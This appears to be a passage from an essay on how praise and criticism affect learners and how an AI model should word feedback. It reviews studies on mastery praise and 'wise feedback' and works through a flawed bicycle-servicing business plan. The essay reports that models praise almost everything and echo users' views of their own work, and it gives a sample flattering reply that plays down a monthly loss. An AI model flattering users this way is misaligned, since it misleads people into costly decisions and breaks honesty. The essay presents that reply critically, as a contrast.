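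Corpus and colleagues conclude that teachers might do best with mastery praise, but the second study doesn't support this very well. Boys were most eager after comparison praise, and 11 of the 12 girls who had heard no praise chose the longer task, a higher share than in any other group. The groups were too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but mastery praise had no reliable advantage over no praise when children already knew they were doing well.

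The first study is closer to a writer's situation, because someone who finishes one story usually starts the next without a verdict on it. Comparison praise is therefore a poor choice for an assistant, and it is also likely to be untrue, because an assistant doesn't normally keep a record of other people's stories. Mastery praise requires a record of only the user's own work. If the writer brings back a second draft, the assistant can truthfully say, "You've cut the explanation, and the ending now depends on the kettle."

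### Criticism with high standards

Many people put a compliment before a criticism to soften it. In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) tested whether this works when students have a reason to distrust the critic. Black and white undergraduates received largely negative comments on an essay from a white reviewer. Some received only the comments, some also read general praise for their enthusiasm and style, and some also read that the reviewer was applying high standards and believed they could meet them.

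With the criticism alone, Black students were more likely than white students to think the reviewer was biased, and they were the least motivated group. General praise did little to help. When the reviewer added the statement about standards and ability, Black students were no more likely than white students to suspect bias. A second experiment found that both halves of the statement mattered. When the reviewer mentioned high standards without saying that the student could reach them, Black students were still less motivated than white students.

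This approach is known as wise feedback. It isn't quite praise, because the reviewer can expect a student to write a good essay without thinking this one is good. Henderlong and Lepper would call it encouragement, so an assistant that withheld praise could still use it.

*Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea in American classrooms. Forty-four seventh-graders, half of them Black and half white, wrote essays about a hero and got their teacher's usual comments, along with a handwritten note. For half of the pupils, the note explained the comments with the words "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them." For the others, it said only that the comments were there to give them feedback. All the teachers were white, and they didn't know which pupil got which note.

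Among Black pupils, 64% of those with the encouraging note revised their essays (about 7 out of 11), compared with 27% of those with the plain one (about 3 out of 11). Among white pupils, the figures were 82% and 64%. The paper's main figures for Black pupils, 71% and 17%, are statistically adjusted.

A second study, with 44 new pupils, required everyone to revise. Black pupils with the encouraging note scored 11.5 out of 15 on average, compared with 9.3 for those with the plain note, and independent markers found a similar advantage. White pupils' average scores with the two notes differed by only about half a point. But neither study found a reliable difference between the encouraging note's effects on the two groups, so the results don't show that it works mainly for Black pupils.

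The later evidence is mixed. According to a summary by the UT Austin College of Liberal Arts, Black pupils who received such feedback had fewer discipline incidents the following year and were more likely to enter college over five years later. Those would be remarkably large effects for one note. But *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) describes a similar experiment with 94 undergraduates that did not reproduce the earlier benefits. These students already trusted their university and instructors, so there may have been little distrust to repair. The original studies, with about 11 pupils in each group, may also have exaggerated the effect.

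Claims about wise feedback have gone further than this evidence supports. In *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) say the benefits can be "transformative", but they also describe the earlier field experiments as small-scale. Their main pilot recruited 36 teachers and looked at the teachers' understanding and confidence, not their pupils' work. Amplify (2024), an education company, has proposed combining wise feedback with messages about growth mindset and mastery, but the proposal isn't evidence that the combination works.

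The teacher's note would probably work less well coming from an assistant. It was meant to answer a specific suspicion about a specific teacher, and pupils had to believe it. Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with B and C averages, because a pupil with a D or an F might have doubted that the teacher had grounds for high expectations. An assistant that tells every user "I know you can do this" has no such grounds. It could instead say, "You trust the reader in the kettle scene, but not yet in the last paragraph." This sets a high standard and shows the writer where they have already met it.

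### What happens when an AI gives the feedback

Without careful instructions, models seem to praise almost everything. Agostini and Picasso collected 245 sets of comments on trainee teachers' lesson plans from seven 2024 models. Every set contained praise, although the models hadn't been told to give any. The models pointed out progress in only 34 to 57% of cases and asked a clarifying question in 14 to 34%.

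GPT-4o checked whether each comment, including its own, contained praise, but did not judge whether the plan deserved it. The paper treats universal praise as a strength, although praise is uninformative when every plan receives it.

Jiaqi Yin and colleagues compared the effects of different styles of chatbot feedback. *An AI chatbot's feedback style can alter your brain activity during learning* (Petrova, 2025) describes their experiment, in which 93 college students learned about the heart and blood vessels from a chatbot in 15 short modules. After each module, the students rated their own understanding. One group then got encouragement, such as "Great! I believe you will do better in the future learning." Another got questions that made them reflect, such as which part was hardest. A control group was told only to take a break and carry on.

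Students in the encouragement and reflection groups remembered more facts than the control group, but only those who had answered reflective questions did better at applying what they had learned to new problems. Petrova opens the article by calling encouragement "better for retaining facts", but the reported results show an advantage only over the suggestion to take a break. The encouragement depended on what students said they understood, so it gave them no new information about how they were doing.

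The brain recordings showed more activity in an area linked to understanding other people's feelings when students got encouragement, and more in areas linked to self-reflection and meaning when they got questions. This suggests the styles engaged students differently, but it doesn't help a company choose between them, since the test scores already show which students learned more.

The experiment couldn't test whether it helps to ask users to judge their own work before the assistant does, because students in all three groups rated themselves first. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a larger study of 704 people, casts doubt on Yin and colleagues' finding that reflective questions made students better at telling which of their answers were right. In that study, feedback that prompted people to think about their own learning made them rely less on an AI assistant, but it did not reliably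 improve their predictions of their test scores or their sense of which answers were correct.

Asking first still makes sense if the assistant needs to know what a writer was trying to do. But models tend to echo users' opinions of their own work, so if the writer answers, "I think the ending is the best part," the assistant may agree. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model record its own assessment before it asks.

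Better wording may not let an AI provide everything a teacher does. *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* reports an experiment in which students' revised essays were equally good, to within 0.35 standard deviations, after AI and teacher feedback. The AI feedback motivated students less, even though the researchers had matched the two kinds of feedback for length, format and focus.

### A flawed business plan

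The differences between the policies are easier to see when a mistake would be expensive. Suppose a user plans to leave their job and service bicycles from a van in office car parks. They would charge £50 a bicycle and expect to service 12 a day, 20 days a month, spending 45 minutes on each. That would bring in £12,000 a month, against costs of £9,000 including their own pay. Three employers have agreed in writing to let the user work in their car parks. The user pastes in the plan and asks what the assistant thinks.

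- With typical flattery: "What a fantastic idea! You clearly have a real head for business, and employers are going to love this. You may want to double-check how many bikes fit into a day, but you should absolutely go for it."
- With neutral description: "The plan assumes twelve services a day, which would take nine hours before any driving. It forecasts income of £12,000 and costs of £9,000 a month. Three employers have agreed to provide space. How many services could you complete in a day?"
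- With calibrated, specific praise: "As it stands, this plan probably loses money. Twelve services take nine hours before any driving. Eight is more realistic, and would bring in £8,000 a month against costs of £9,000. The three written agreements are the best part, because they give you somewhere to work from the first day. They don't show that staff will pay £50, though. Could you take a few days' leave and try it at one site before you resign?"

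The flattering reply mentions the problem but makes it sound so minor that someone could read it without learning that the business would lose about £1,000 a month. It also predicts that employers in general will love the idea but doesn't mention the three real agreements. "A head for business" is person praise, so if the van fails, the user may decide that they never had one. "You should absolutely go for it" adds pressure at the wrong moment.

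The neutral reply is accurate, and a careful reader could work out the loss from it, but it doesn't show how serious a problem the nine hours are. People often take neutral replies as approval, so some users would resign anyway. Others might notice the loss and abandon the whole plan, including the agreements that took them weeks to get.

The calibrated reply begins with the loss because the user's decision depends on it. The compliment comes later, to identify what the user should keep if they redesign the rest, not to soften the bad news. One such redesign would be to charge £60, which would bring in £9,600 from eight services a day. The assistant also gives a reason for the praise and states what the agreements don't prove. If the user had no agreements, the assistant should leave out the sentence about them and not look for something else to compliment.

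The reply doesn't praise the user for working hard, because the assistant can't tell whether they did. The user may have spent a month on the plan or had another AI write it in a minute. Even if the effort was real, a user who has just read that the plan loses money might hear praise for effort as a consolation prize, as some older pupils do.

### Training and testing

A developer could train a model to do this with pairs of documents that differ in one respect. In one pair, only one version of the van plan has the three agreements. In another, one version expects twelve services a day and the other eight, with corresponding costs. Training would reward the model for praising the agreements when they are there and omitting that praise when they aren't. It would also have to reward the model for catching the loss, or the model could score well by finding small merits and ignoring large faults.

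The same kind of pair makes a good test of whether praise is informative. Suppose a model praises a strength in 70% of the plans that have it and in 5% of otherwise identical plans that don't. If a user thinks there is an even chance that their plan has that strength, the model's praise for it should raise their estimate to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05), or about 93%. The developer could also show people a compliment without the rest of the reply and ask which of ten plans it describes. If they choose correctly little more than one time in ten, the compliment wasn't specific.

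Praise can pass the second test and still be undeserved. "Your twelve-a-day target shows real ambition" could only be about a plan like this one, but it compliments the user on the mistake that would make the business fail. Training could easily produce more praise like this. Rashkin and colleagues found that raters agree much better on whether a comment is specific than on whether a story is good enough, so a company that rewards what its raters can score reliably will tend to get detailed praise, whether or not the work merits it. Planted differences help with this problem in business plans and mathematics, but a developer can't plant a tired metaphor in a story and be sure that every reader will dislike it.

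Vaguer praise can also seem specific. One comment that Agostini and Picasso quote praises trainees for structuring their plan "clearly and logically". It names a feature of the work, but it would fit almost any plan with headings. A developer who used Agostini and Picasso's count of praise as a training target would teach a model to add such a sentence every time.

To give process praise, an assistant must either see the process, such as a revision over three drafts, or ask about it. If the user explains that they got the agreements by servicing each manager's own bicycle for free, the assistant can praise that method, which the user could repeat with a fourth employer, though it is still relying only on the user's account.

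People also differ in how they use and respond to praise. Henderlong and Lepper note that explicit praise may not exist in some cultures, such as that of the Gusii of Kenya. The rule against comparisons may also suit some places less than others. Henderlong Corpus and Good cite research on American and Chinese college students which suggests that praise, especially comparison with others, may increase confidence more in students from collectivist cultures. They also cite a study in which adults felt worse after praise that didn't match their own experience of the task.

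It would be risky for an assistant to guess a user's background and adjust its praise to fit. Teachers tend to give minority students overly positive feedback, which can deprive the students of information they need to improve. Yeager and colleagues warn that students may also take this feedback as a sign of low expectations. An assistant that drew conclusions from a name or a spelling mistake could repeat that error with very many people, who might not notice because each would see only a friendly reply.

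Users could tell the assistant what kind of feedback they want, though they shouldn't have to keep repeating it. *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* (2026) found that learners responded quite differently to empathetic, motivational and task-focused replies, and that constantly adjusting the settings interrupted their conversations. One question at the start would often be enough, and the most useful one is probably what the work is for. Someone who has to read a eulogy aloud in an hour mostly needs to know whether it is good enough, but the same person could use a full list of faults for a competition entry due in a month.
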